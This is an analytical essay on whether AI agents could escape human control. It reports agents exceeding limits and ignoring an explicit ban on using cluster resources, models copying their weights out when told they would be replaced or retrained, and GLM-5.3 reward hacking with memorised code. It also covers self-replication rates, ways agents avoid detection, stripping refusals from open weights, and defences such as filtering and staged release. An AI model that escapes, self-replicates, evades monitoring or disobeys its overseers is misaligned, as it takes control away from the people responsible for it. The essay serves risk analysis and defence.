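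Palisade agrees that defenders could look for large transfers, unusual GPU use, new model-serving programs and network scanning, but gives several reasons why they might still miss an agent. The agents in its experiment moved the weights in four different ways and configured each copy differently, so no single pattern identified them. Some downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, which nobody had suggested and which thousands of legitimate users do every day. Companies that own GPUs also regularly move large models, so a large transfer may not stand out. Making a copy took the agents 30 to 60 minutes, whereas Palisade cites a median of ten days for an organisation to detect an intrusion.

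The last figure allows a rough estimate of R. In ten days, a copy that needs 30 to 60 minutes per attempt can make 240 to 480 attempts, one after another. If one attempt in a hundred reaches a suitable machine and a third of those succeed, R is between 0.8 and 1.6. The agent might die out after a few copies or spread indefinitely, depending on assumptions that nobody can check.

Both ends of that range are uncertain. An agent could make more attempts than estimated, because it would spend much less than half an hour on an unsuitable machine. But it would probably also be caught sooner than the ten-day figure suggests. That figure covers intrusions in general, including quiet ones, whereas someone paying for a GPU is likely to notice fairly soon that it is busy with something else. After the first few discoveries, other defenders would know what to look for. The success rate would also be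 lower against machines with real defences.

For household devices, the closest data to a removal rate comes from the Mirai malware. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, 92 percent of infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined customers with infected devices, compared with 74 percent when nobody notified the customers. If infections disappear at a constant rate, they last an average of about five and a half days with quarantine and ten days without notification.

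At 28 to 51 hours for each set-up, an agent on a household device would have time for roughly five to nine set-ups in ten days, or three to five if providers used quarantine, and some of those would fail. If each copy also needed several devices, quarantine alone might push R below 1. Mirai's figures may not apply to an AI worm, which might hide better or adapt to the clean-up. Still, slow replication gives defenders time they wouldn't have against the GPU version. Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to take days to double.

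The calculation treats R as fixed, but R would change as the agent spread. The agent would compromise the easiest machines first, and owners would secure others once they heard about the attack. Both would lower R, while agents that learned from one another's notes would raise it. A worm could therefore spread rapidly for a while and then stall, as conventional worms often do.

### Whether agents replicate without instructions

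In the Palisade, Anthropic and Fudan replication tests, researchers told the agents to spread or copy a model, so the tests measure capability. Measuring propensity, the tendency to replicate without being asked, requires different experiments, because an agent that can copy itself when told to may never do so otherwise.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether agents replicate without being told to. Each agent ran an online service on a cluster of computers and had to keep the service's response time below 50 milliseconds. The service slowed down when many users arrived at once. One possible solution was to start more copies of the service. The agent had a command that could do this, but its instructions did not tell it to make copies.

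Zhang and colleagues ran ten trials for each model. Because some copying was reasonable in this task, they checked whether an agent started more copies than the job required. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B did so in every trial, starting 66 copies in total. Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model, never did and started 20 in total. Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-70B also never started too many, but it often failed to finish the job. The researchers tested 21 models across two kinds of task and concluded that more than half showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

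"Uncontrolled" is too strong a word for most of this copying. The copies stayed on a cluster that the agents' owners controlled, and an inexperienced system administrator might also start six copies when two would be enough. Nothing in the load-balancing task shows an agent trying to keep itself running or get onto someone else's machine.

Both models started too many copies less often when they reasoned before answering, though with only ten trials per setting, the differences could easily be chance. Qwen3-32B started too many in eight trials with reasoning and in all ten without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B did so in five trials with reasoning and seven without. The researchers suggest that reasoning made the models more confident that they had solved the problem, so they stopped sooner.

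In a variation of the test more relevant to control, the instructions explicitly forbade the agent to use the cluster's resources, which conflicted with its job of keeping the service fast. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in two of ten trials, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies altogether. But Qwen3-32B still made copies in nine trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all ten.

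Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the best risk scores in the main test because it never made more copies than it needed. Yet it disregarded a direct prohibition every time. The score measures unneeded copies and doesn't account for disobedience, which matters more for escape. The instructions contradicted each other, so an agent had to break one to follow the other. A safer agent would have told its owner about the conflict.

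Other researchers have seen models try to copy themselves in more artificial situations. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites Meinke and colleagues, who found in 2024 that frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that they would be replaced. It also cites an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model took the chance to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. These results show that a model can act this way for reasons of its own, but they give little indication of how often one would in normal use, because the researchers had created both the threat and the opportunity.

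The best evidence that agents don't try to spread on their own comes from the UK AI Security Institute. It reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though models' success rate on its replication tasks rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues saw that OpenClaw agents with plenty of freedom rarely or never took on long projects unless someone told them to.

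However, a rare tendency to replicate might not show up in tests. If agents tried to replicate once in a million runs, an evaluation with a few thousand runs would almost certainly include no attempts, but a tool with many millions of users would produce some. The agents would spread only if those attempts succeeded, and most attempts would presumably come from agents in sandboxes or on machines that their owners could switch off.

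Palisade suggests the tendency could grow as companies train agents to pursue longer projects. An agent with a month-long job is more likely to finish it if nobody shuts it down and it has plenty of computing power, so training might reward it for preventing shutdown and protecting its computing power. The argument is old and plausible, but the institute's results up to 2025 don't show such a trend. Training could also reward an agent for stopping when asked, since customers don't want to buy an agent that refuses to stop.

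A worm that someone releases on purpose doesn't need to develop a tendency to spread, because its deployer can tell it to and has to write that instruction only once. In Palisade's chain across four machines, each copy passed the original prompt to the next.

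## Whether the gap defeats the claim that escape is implausible

Written out as an argument, the claim that AI agents are unlikely to escape has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents run inside sandboxes, with limited permissions and human approval for risky actions.
2. These controls hold, even if an agent tries to get round them.
3. Escape is therefore implausible in the near term.

If a deployer leaves out the controls, the first premise is false for that agent. How much this matters depends on how many such agents there are, what they can do, and what "implausible" means.

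### Who makes the argument

Few people state the claim this bluntly. The Understanding AI essay comes close, but it is mainly about organisations that want to supervise their agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is broader. It describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and argues that staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

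Narayanan and Kapoor don't have much confidence in approval gates. They expect that a person who has to approve every action will either start approving without checking or lose out to a less careful competitor. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts, which suggests the first prediction was right. Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in audits, monitoring, narrow permissions, and automatic cut-offs that stop a system when it crosses a set limit.

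They also saw the gap, conceding in their essay that "perhaps even an AI control failure by a relatively inconspicuous deployer" could be catastrophic, for example if an agent escaped and copied itself. They class this as a misalignment risk, meaning that the AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user, and they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger they discuss. Their main answer is that "the primary defense against misalignment, again, lies downstream", in better security for the systems that an agent might attack. Such defences work whether or not the deployer is careful, so the gap does not weaken this part of their case.

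The gap is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about incentives. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write, and they expect people to stay in control mainly because of market forces. That is plausible for a company with customers, but a hobbyist has nothing to sell, and most of the harm from a runaway agent would fall on strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor explain past races to the bottom on safety, such as those in meatpacking and steamboats, by companies' ability to shift the harm onto other people. They say regulation ends such races by making the companies bear the consequences. But that requires someone to trace the harm to its source, which would be hard with an agent that an unknown person started on a rented server.

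An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, whose two authors say they have no special expertise in AI, comes closer to relying on controls. It finds "no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment" in commercially released models, "subject to reasonable safeguards". That may well be true, but it doesn't cover the agents in dispute, which run without safeguards, and the essay doesn't claim that those agents are safe. It argues that people should worry more about how humans will misuse AI.

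### Three things the claim could mean

"Escape is implausible" could mean that a typical agent won't escape, that no agent will, or that the most capable agents won't.

The gap barely affects the claim that escape is implausible for a typical agent. Most agents answer email or edit code, have at least some restrictions, and show no sign of trying to escape. A few thousand people running agents without controls would not change what is typical.

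The claim that no agent will escape is much stronger, because a single exception refutes it. Suppose, for illustration, that a million agents each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of escaping this year. Any given agent would almost certainly not escape, but there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. The gap threatens this reading most, because agents without controls are the most likely to escape.

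The most capable agents use hosted models, which their developers guard and can switch off. An open-weight agent running uncontrolled on someone's server would not refute a claim about the most capable agents. The gap matters to this reading only if open-weight models catch up with hosted ones, or if "the most capable agents" means those that reach some dangerous level of skill rather than whichever are best at the time.

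The claim that escape is implausible is a reason not to worry only if it covers every agent that could do serious harm, including those whose deployers never installed a sandbox. It doesn't need to cover agents that couldn't do such harm.

### How a few uncontrolled agents can dominate the risk

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million agents are running, all equally capable and equally likely to try to escape, and that 1 percent of them have no controls. An agent without controls has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping in a year, and controls cut that chance to one in a million.

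The 10,000 uncontrolled agents would then produce 10 escapes a year on average, and the 990,000 controlled agents would produce about 1. The uncontrolled 1 percent would account for about 91 percent of expected escapes.

The general formula is:

expected escapes = N × p × (u + (1 − u) / k)

N is the number of agents, p is the chance that an agent without controls escapes, u is the share of agents without controls, and k is the factor by which controls reduce that chance. As controls improve, k grows and the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the first term, u, doesn't change. If u is 1 percent, even perfect controls can only cut the total to a hundredth of what it would be if nobody used any.

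The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Yearly escapes, uncontrolled agents | Yearly escapes, controlled agents | Uncontrolled share of escapes | Yearly escapes if nobody used controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 1 | 91% | 1,000 |
| Perfect controls | 10 | 0 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Half as many uncontrolled agents | 5 | 1 | 83% | 1,000 |
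| Controls cut the chance only tenfold | 10 | 99 | 9% | 1,000 |
| Agents almost unable to escape | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 91% | 0.001 |

In the starting case, controls prevent about 989 escapes a year. Making them perfect would prevent only 1 more, while persuading half of the uncontrolled deployers to use the existing controls would prevent 5 more.

The argument reaches its limit in the last row, where an agent without controls has only a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping. Uncontrolled agents still account for 91 percent of the expected escapes, but the total is about one every 90,000 years, so escape is implausible. This is mainly because the agents can't escape or don't try. Even if every deployer removed the controls, the expected rate would still be only one escape in a thousand years.

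Because deployers can leave the controls off, the existence of controls doesn't prove that no agent will escape, though the claim could still be true. Its defenders can argue instead that agents lack the ability or inclination to escape. ChaosGPT, for instance, had no approval gate and got nowhere because it was a weak agent. But this defence depends on the model rather than the sandbox, so it needs checking again with each new model.

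Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to this calculation. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. That is a good reason not to treat 10 escapes a year as a forecast. The 91 percent figure depends only on how many agents lack controls and how much controls help, not on p. But nobody has measured either of these for self-hosted agents, so the example shows only how the risk could be distributed.

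The example also assumes that controlled and uncontrolled agents are equally capable. If the controlled agents instead used better models that would be ten times as likely to escape without controls, each group would produce about 10 escapes. If those models were a hundred times as likely to escape, the uncontrolled agents would account for only 9 percent of the total. The uncontrolled agents' share of escapes therefore depends heavily on the difference in capability between hosted and open-weight models.

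### How far open-weight models trail

An agent would need hacking skill to spread by breaking into other computers. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this skill with 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need deep expertise. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February.

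GLM-5.2 did less well on a longer task, a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI concluded that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

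The seven-month gap is probably the better guide to escape, because escape would also be a long task in which each step depends on the last. But AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such tests and can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of the task. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

US government testers at CAISI reached similar figures. Their *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in hacking skill and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. That puts GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

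CAISI also found a reason to distrust public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42 and 61. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a hosted model with restricted access, scored 80 on the same test. Developers can train on public problems, deliberately or by accident, so a lag estimated from public tests may be too short.

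The best open-weight model also keeps changing. CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 at building exploits, with a score of 32 percent. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

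#### The tests of GLM-5.3

In late September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares them with a CAISI assessment from earlier that month. One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In Anthropic's version, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 tasks from Anthropic's own benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded on those tasks.

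The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough that they could be due to chance. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview because it thought the model was too dangerous to release publicly, and about four months later anyone could download a model that did nearly as well on these tests. Before GLM-5.3 came out, AISI had warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the jump Mythos Preview made in April, but GLM-5.3 soon did, at least in building exploits.

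CAISI's assessment was less favorable. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking, but put it about four months behind the best American models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 100 percent for the best American model. On ExploitGym, the scores were 9.4 and 44.4. These figures look so different from Anthropic's partly because of the scoring. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and divided by the number of attempts.

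The two assessments also used different baselines. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, whereas CAISI compared it with the best available in September. GLM-5.3 could therefore have caught up with Mythos Preview and still be four months behind the leaders. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, CAISI also found GLM-5.3 similar to Mythos at automating exploits.

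Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it ends its report by asking governments to test that model's successors. Vonk thinks the request can be both sincere and convenient. CAISI sells no products, but it is an agency of a government that competes with China.

The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could plan and carry out whole attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. In those three, it got into a simulated network through one application, moved between machines and extracted the target data. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw a hosted model, GPT-5.2, make the same progression about eight months earlier, which again suggests that open-weight models lag further behind hosted ones on longer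 tasks.

#### What the lag means for the claim

The lag between open-weight and hosted models is a good defence of the claim that escape is implausible for the most capable agents, since those agents still run on hosted models. If the claim covers every agent that could do serious harm, the lag defends it only temporarily.

Suppose a hosted model first becomes able to survive outside its developer's control in January, and that its developer's controls work perfectly. If open-weight models lag by four to eight months, an equally capable one would become available to download sometime between May and September, and someone could run it with no controls. If "near term" means the next few years, it is long enough for many such lags. Hardware would still limit who could run the model, but the quality of the original developer's sandbox would no longer matter.

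A few months can still be very useful to defenders. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which people with access to the best hosted models can find and fix flaws before similar skills become available without safeguards. Defences against a model that was dangerous in January may be much better by September. Fixing flaws in this way is the downstream protection that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it works against agents whose deployers installed no safety controls.

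But people have to install the fixes. In Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack on Chrome. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that building the attack took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. An up-to-date browser would presumably resist it. Many old devices never get updates, though, and an agent looking for somewhere to run could attack those instead.

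The lag could also grow if developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that at least one Chinese company takes the danger seriously enough to wait. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary precautions with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws.

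### What deployers want and what agents want

Hardly anyone wants an agent they can't stop. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to train models to follow instructions, and the effects of that training come with the weights. A careless deployer who doesn't use a sandbox still gets a model that will probably stop when told to.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system that takes orders too literally should fail long before it can do much damage.

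This reply is better than it may look, because it doesn't require the deployer to do anything. Most of the agents people have run with few controls did more or less what their owners asked, or failed in ordinary ways. But the gradual promotion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is something organisations do, whereas a hobbyist can download a model the day it is released and immediately give it full control of a computer and a credit card.

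Models also don't always follow even simple instructions. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code that it remembered from its training data. The model repeatedly reproduced such code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular considers this reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by breaking the rules of the task. Irregular warned that developers who reward such answers during training may strengthen the behaviour, and recommended that organisations test how well the model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom.

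Copying remembered code is very different from resisting shutdown, and a model may not always be able to tell code it remembers from code it has worked out. Still, the restriction was explicit. A comparable test of whether GLM-5.3 stops when told to would be more useful here, but Help Net Security does not describe one.

Obedience does not help if the deployer wants to release an agent that nobody can stop. Such a person would want a model that complies with everything. Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals by editing its weights, using about $4,400 of computing, and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that the altered model refused between 2 and 12 percent of harmful requests, depending on the test. It did as well as the original on science questions and scored only a few percent lower on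 some hacking tests. According to Vonk, others had put altered versions online within days of the model's release.

#### Whether an agent needs a motive

Another reply is that agents have no reason to escape. The Breakthrough Journal essay gives little credence to the idea that AI is close to acting on motivations of its own, and it explains the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents without assuming such motivations. In training, the models had sometimes cheated undetected and been rewarded for it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured sandbox, and they used the tactics that had worked before.

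That explanation may well be right, but it doesn't rule out escape. If agents can learn in training that getting around restrictions helps them finish a task, they may do the same when a person tries to shut them down. An agent could then keep itself running to finish a mundane task, without any drive to survive. The essay itself says that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

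It also argues that every high-profile incident occurred in tests that companies had designed to push models to their limits. But companies watch their own tests far more closely than anyone watches agents on private computers, so incidents in tests are the most likely to become public. Still, thousands of people have run OpenClaw with broad access to their accounts, and nobody has reported an agent that resisted being shut down. If such resistance were common, someone would probably have noticed.

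The best evidence that accidental escape is unlikely for now is still AISI's finding that models made no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its evaluations up to 2025. This is a much better reason than sandboxes, because a lack of motive lowers p in the formula for every agent, with or without controls. It doesn't apply when a person deliberately releases an agent and supplies the motive in the prompt.

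### Whether a weak rogue agent would matter

A defender could also accept that some weak agent may escape but argue that it won't do much harm. AI safety researchers debated this online in 2024 when discussing autonomous replication and adaptation, an agent's ability to copy itself, get the resources it needs and adjust when conditions change.

The main sceptic in the debate thought this ability was useful as a warning sign but not very dangerous by itself, since many people can rent computers and install software. He worried more about scenarios involving expert or superhuman hacking, which is much harder. He also argued that rogue agents would become obsolete unless they improved as fast as the leading AI companies' models, and that they would have to do so with far less computing power. A large group of agents would have more labour but would be easier to detect. He conceded that it might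 be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but thought it would be fairly easy to stop them from spending it on computing.

Others disagreed about access to computing power. One participant said that untracked chips existed all over the world and that many companies rented them out with almost no identity checks. Escaped agents, like those in METR's model, could get hardware through intermediaries and split into many hidden groups, which might be as hard to eliminate as insurgencies or criminal hacking networks. Another participant said they had rented three servers the week before, each with eight H100 chips, without any identity check.

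But the claim behind this reply was only that agents with roughly human abilities might be very difficult to shut down completely, even if the whole world tried. The participant who made it did not expect rogue agents to get even 5 percent of the world's chips, and did not think that fairly dumb agents could cause a massive disaster by replicating.

The most interesting disagreement was about what would happen if governments decided to slow AI development. Rogue agents would not take part in the slowdown, so they might overtake the companies that did. The sceptic replied that governments able to coordinate a slowdown could also coordinate to cut off rogue agents' access to computing power. His opponent agreed that this would reduce the danger but not remove it. His personal guess was that fairly powerful rogue AIs might make a serious slowdown 20 percent less likely to work. This guess gives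 a reason to care about rogue agents that are too weak to threaten anyone directly.

Open-weight models also weaken the sceptic's argument about obsolescence. He assumed that rogue agents would have to do their own research to keep up. An agent in 2026 could download a better model whenever a company published one, so it might stay four to eight months behind the leaders without doing any research. It would need enough hardware to run each new model, might have no reason to replace itself with something that could behave differently, and would never overtake the leaders this way. But a small population of agents that does little harm in its first year might do more later.

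The sceptic is probably right that a weak rogue agent would at first be more of a nuisance than a catastrophe. But someone who relies on this reply is no longer arguing that no agent will escape, only that escaped agents won't do serious harm.

### When careful organisations fail

Recent incidents also weaken the premise that controls hold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models got into the systems of real organisations during security tests that had gone wrong. AISI also had an incident in its own testing, although it had allowed its agents to use the internet and they did not break out of its sandboxes. None of these was a full escape, but all three organisations know far more about controlling agents than most deployers do.

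These failures weaken the case against open-weight models, even if amateurs contain their agents less well than experts do. If sandboxes often fail, most escapes will come from the many agents that have one, and the few deployers who leave them out will add relatively few. In the fourth row of the table, where controls cut the chance of escape only tenfold, the expected number of escapes rises from 11 a year to 109, and the uncontrolled agents' share falls from 91 percent to 9.

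The failures therefore weaken the claim that escape is implausible, but they also make the gap a less important objection to it. Anyone who thinks the failures prove that controls don't work should worry mainly about the AI companies' own agents, which use the best models and have the most computing power.

The incidents are not clear proof of that, however. According to the Breakthrough Journal, OpenAI had deliberately switched off powerful safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. AISI had chosen to allow internet access. To that extent, there were no controls to fail. A company testing a model's hacking skills has good reasons to remove its restrictions, just as a hurried programmer has reasons to skip approval prompts, and it can misjudge the danger in the same way. So the incidents partly support the objection that deployers leave controls out, and they show that the problem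 is not confined to open weights or to careless people.

No provider can cut off an open-weight agent once it gets out. Escapes by uncontrolled open-weight agents may therefore be harder to end than other escapes, however small their share of the total.

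## Controls that do not need the deployer's consent

If deployers can't be counted on to install controls, other people have to make escape implausible in ways that don't need the deployer's consent. A developer can change a model before publishing its weights, or decide not to publish them. Cloud companies can turn away suspicious customers, other computer owners can make their machines harder to break into, and governments can punish people for what their agents do.

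### Before the weights are published

The developer's control ends at release. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), downloadable models are distinctive partly because developers cannot withdraw access to them or monitor their use. A developer who discovers a danger after release can warn people and publish a safer version, but cannot remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

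#### Testing a model after hostile fine-tuning

Developers have often tested open-weight models by measuring how many dangerous requests the released version refuses, which is a poor guide to what a model can do after someone retrains it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore retrained the larger version as an attacker might (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had skilled engineers and over a million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

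They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them but kept its other abilities. They then trained it in biology, using a web browser and specialist problem sets. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI had already judged that o3, one of its hosted models, was below the risk level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. If the worst version of gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it would be below High too. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal. The hacking training hardly helped, and no model, including o3,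 completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The retrained model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too early on an approach that was working.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They provide little evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026, which are much stronger. GLM-5.3, for example, has got through some of Irregular's simulated networks, though not the ones used in these tests. Even in August 2025, o3 was not the most demanding comparison available, since OpenAI was already treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology.

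The method is still useful, but Wallace and colleagues did not test for escape, including whether the model could copy itself to another machine. A developer could also run a test like Palisade's on the retrained model. The study left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss was nowhere near a high level of it.

Comparing a new model with existing ones also has a weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Each release can look harmless next to the one before while the total risk climbs. If each of ten successive releases made attackers 5 percent more capable (an invented figure), attackers would end up 63 percent more capable than at the start.

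Testing burdens legitimate users with little more than a delay, but it doesn't restrict what any deployer does. It helps only if the developer runs the test and is willing to hold the model back. Özcan and colleagues note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable tests.

#### Filtering the training data

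A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents. In the stricter version of the filter, the researchers removed all of these, about 8 percent of the main training set. In the other, they used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless.

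The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also resisted an attacker's attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Methods that developers apply after the main training failed more than ten times sooner.

Filtering apparently has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared it with o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that reduction. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering by adjusting the weights between ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Both experiments used models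 far smaller than GLM-5.2.

Filtering dangerous information out of the training data constrains an unwilling deployer more than anything else a developer can build into the weights, because the deployer can't switch on knowledge the model never learned. But O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt, and an agent with web search can find that information itself. None of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

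Filtering training data would probably do little to prevent escape, even if it worked perfectly. To copy itself, an agent has to rent or reach a server, install software, move files and start a program, and customers pay for programming agents that can do these things. By contrast, few customers want a model that knows how to make a pathogen more infectious, so the developer gives up little by removing that knowledge. A developer could filter out material on exploiting security flaws, which would make it harder for an agent to break into a server, but security teams want that knowledge.

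#### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's refusals survive later changes to its weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it works by trying nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened. For each pairing of model and attack, the study searched 40 settings for the most damaging one, as a patient attacker would. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that complies with every request but can no longer do anything useful poses little threat.

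At least one attack pushed each of the 21 models above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of retraining steps, but outside testers usually break them within a few hundred.

If a defence of this kind worked, it would restrict even malicious deployers and barely inconvenience ordinary users. For now, it works mainly when deployers don't try to remove it, and it can fail even then. Retraining a model on harmless data, for instance to make it better at customer service, can weaken its refusals, so a careless deployer might remove a safeguard without knowing it was there.

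Another limitation of the defences in *TamperBench* is that they protect an agent's refusal of harmful requests, not its obedience to a stop command. An agent that refuses to write malware may or may not stop when its owner tells it to. Developers could in principle try to make that obedience tamper-resistant too, but someone releasing a worm would have the same reasons to attack that defence.

#### Staged and tiered release

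Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, and the Beijing-based Concordia AI have jointly written a set of rules for deciding when to publish weights. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model in full. A yellow model goes out in stages or only to vetted users, and a red one stays unpublished while the developer reassesses it. The framework recommends judging a model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, and setting a lower risk threshold than for a hosted model, because the developer can't correct a mistake after publishing the weights.

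GLM-5.3 is an example of a staged release. Z.ai first let vetted security companies test the model, then gave more people access through its own servers, and finally published the weights. The early stages gave defenders a head start, and Z.ai could still cut off anyone's access. Once the weights were published, Z.ai had no more control over GLM-5.3 than over any earlier model.

A tiered system could leave out that last step permanently. Özcan and colleagues suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would make wider access depend partly on whether a model's safeguards survive hostile retraining. No current model would pass that test, according to the results in *TamperBench*.

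Withholding the weights is the only measure at this stage that binds everyone, because even an unwilling deployer can't run weights that nobody has published. It also burdens legitimate users the most, since they lose a model they could have adapted, studied and run in private. Sharing the weights with a large number of vetted people is a compromise, but it is prone to leaks. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum.

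Tiered release also works only if most of the leading developers take part. If five companies can build a model of a given strength and four hold theirs back, deployers will download the fifth company's model.

### At the computing power

Agents built on large models usually run on rented servers. Cloud companies can limit who uses these servers by asking customers for an identity document or a traceable means of payment before renting to them, and by watching for abuse afterwards. A company can notice, without reading an agent's prompts, that a rented machine is scanning thousands of strangers' computers, and victims complain to it as well.

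Both measures work on the agent itself as well as on an unwilling deployer. An agent that leaves its owner's computer and tries to rent another has to get past the check without its owner's help. Agents failed to do this in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, though newer agents may succeed.

The checks are only as good as those of the least careful company that rents out suitable machines. The participant in the 2024 online debate who had rented powerful servers without an identity check presumably found them without much searching. Some proposals also monitor the training of models rather than their use. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have made cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training large models. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, but a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 runs on eight chips, so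 an agent would never come near a threshold set for training.

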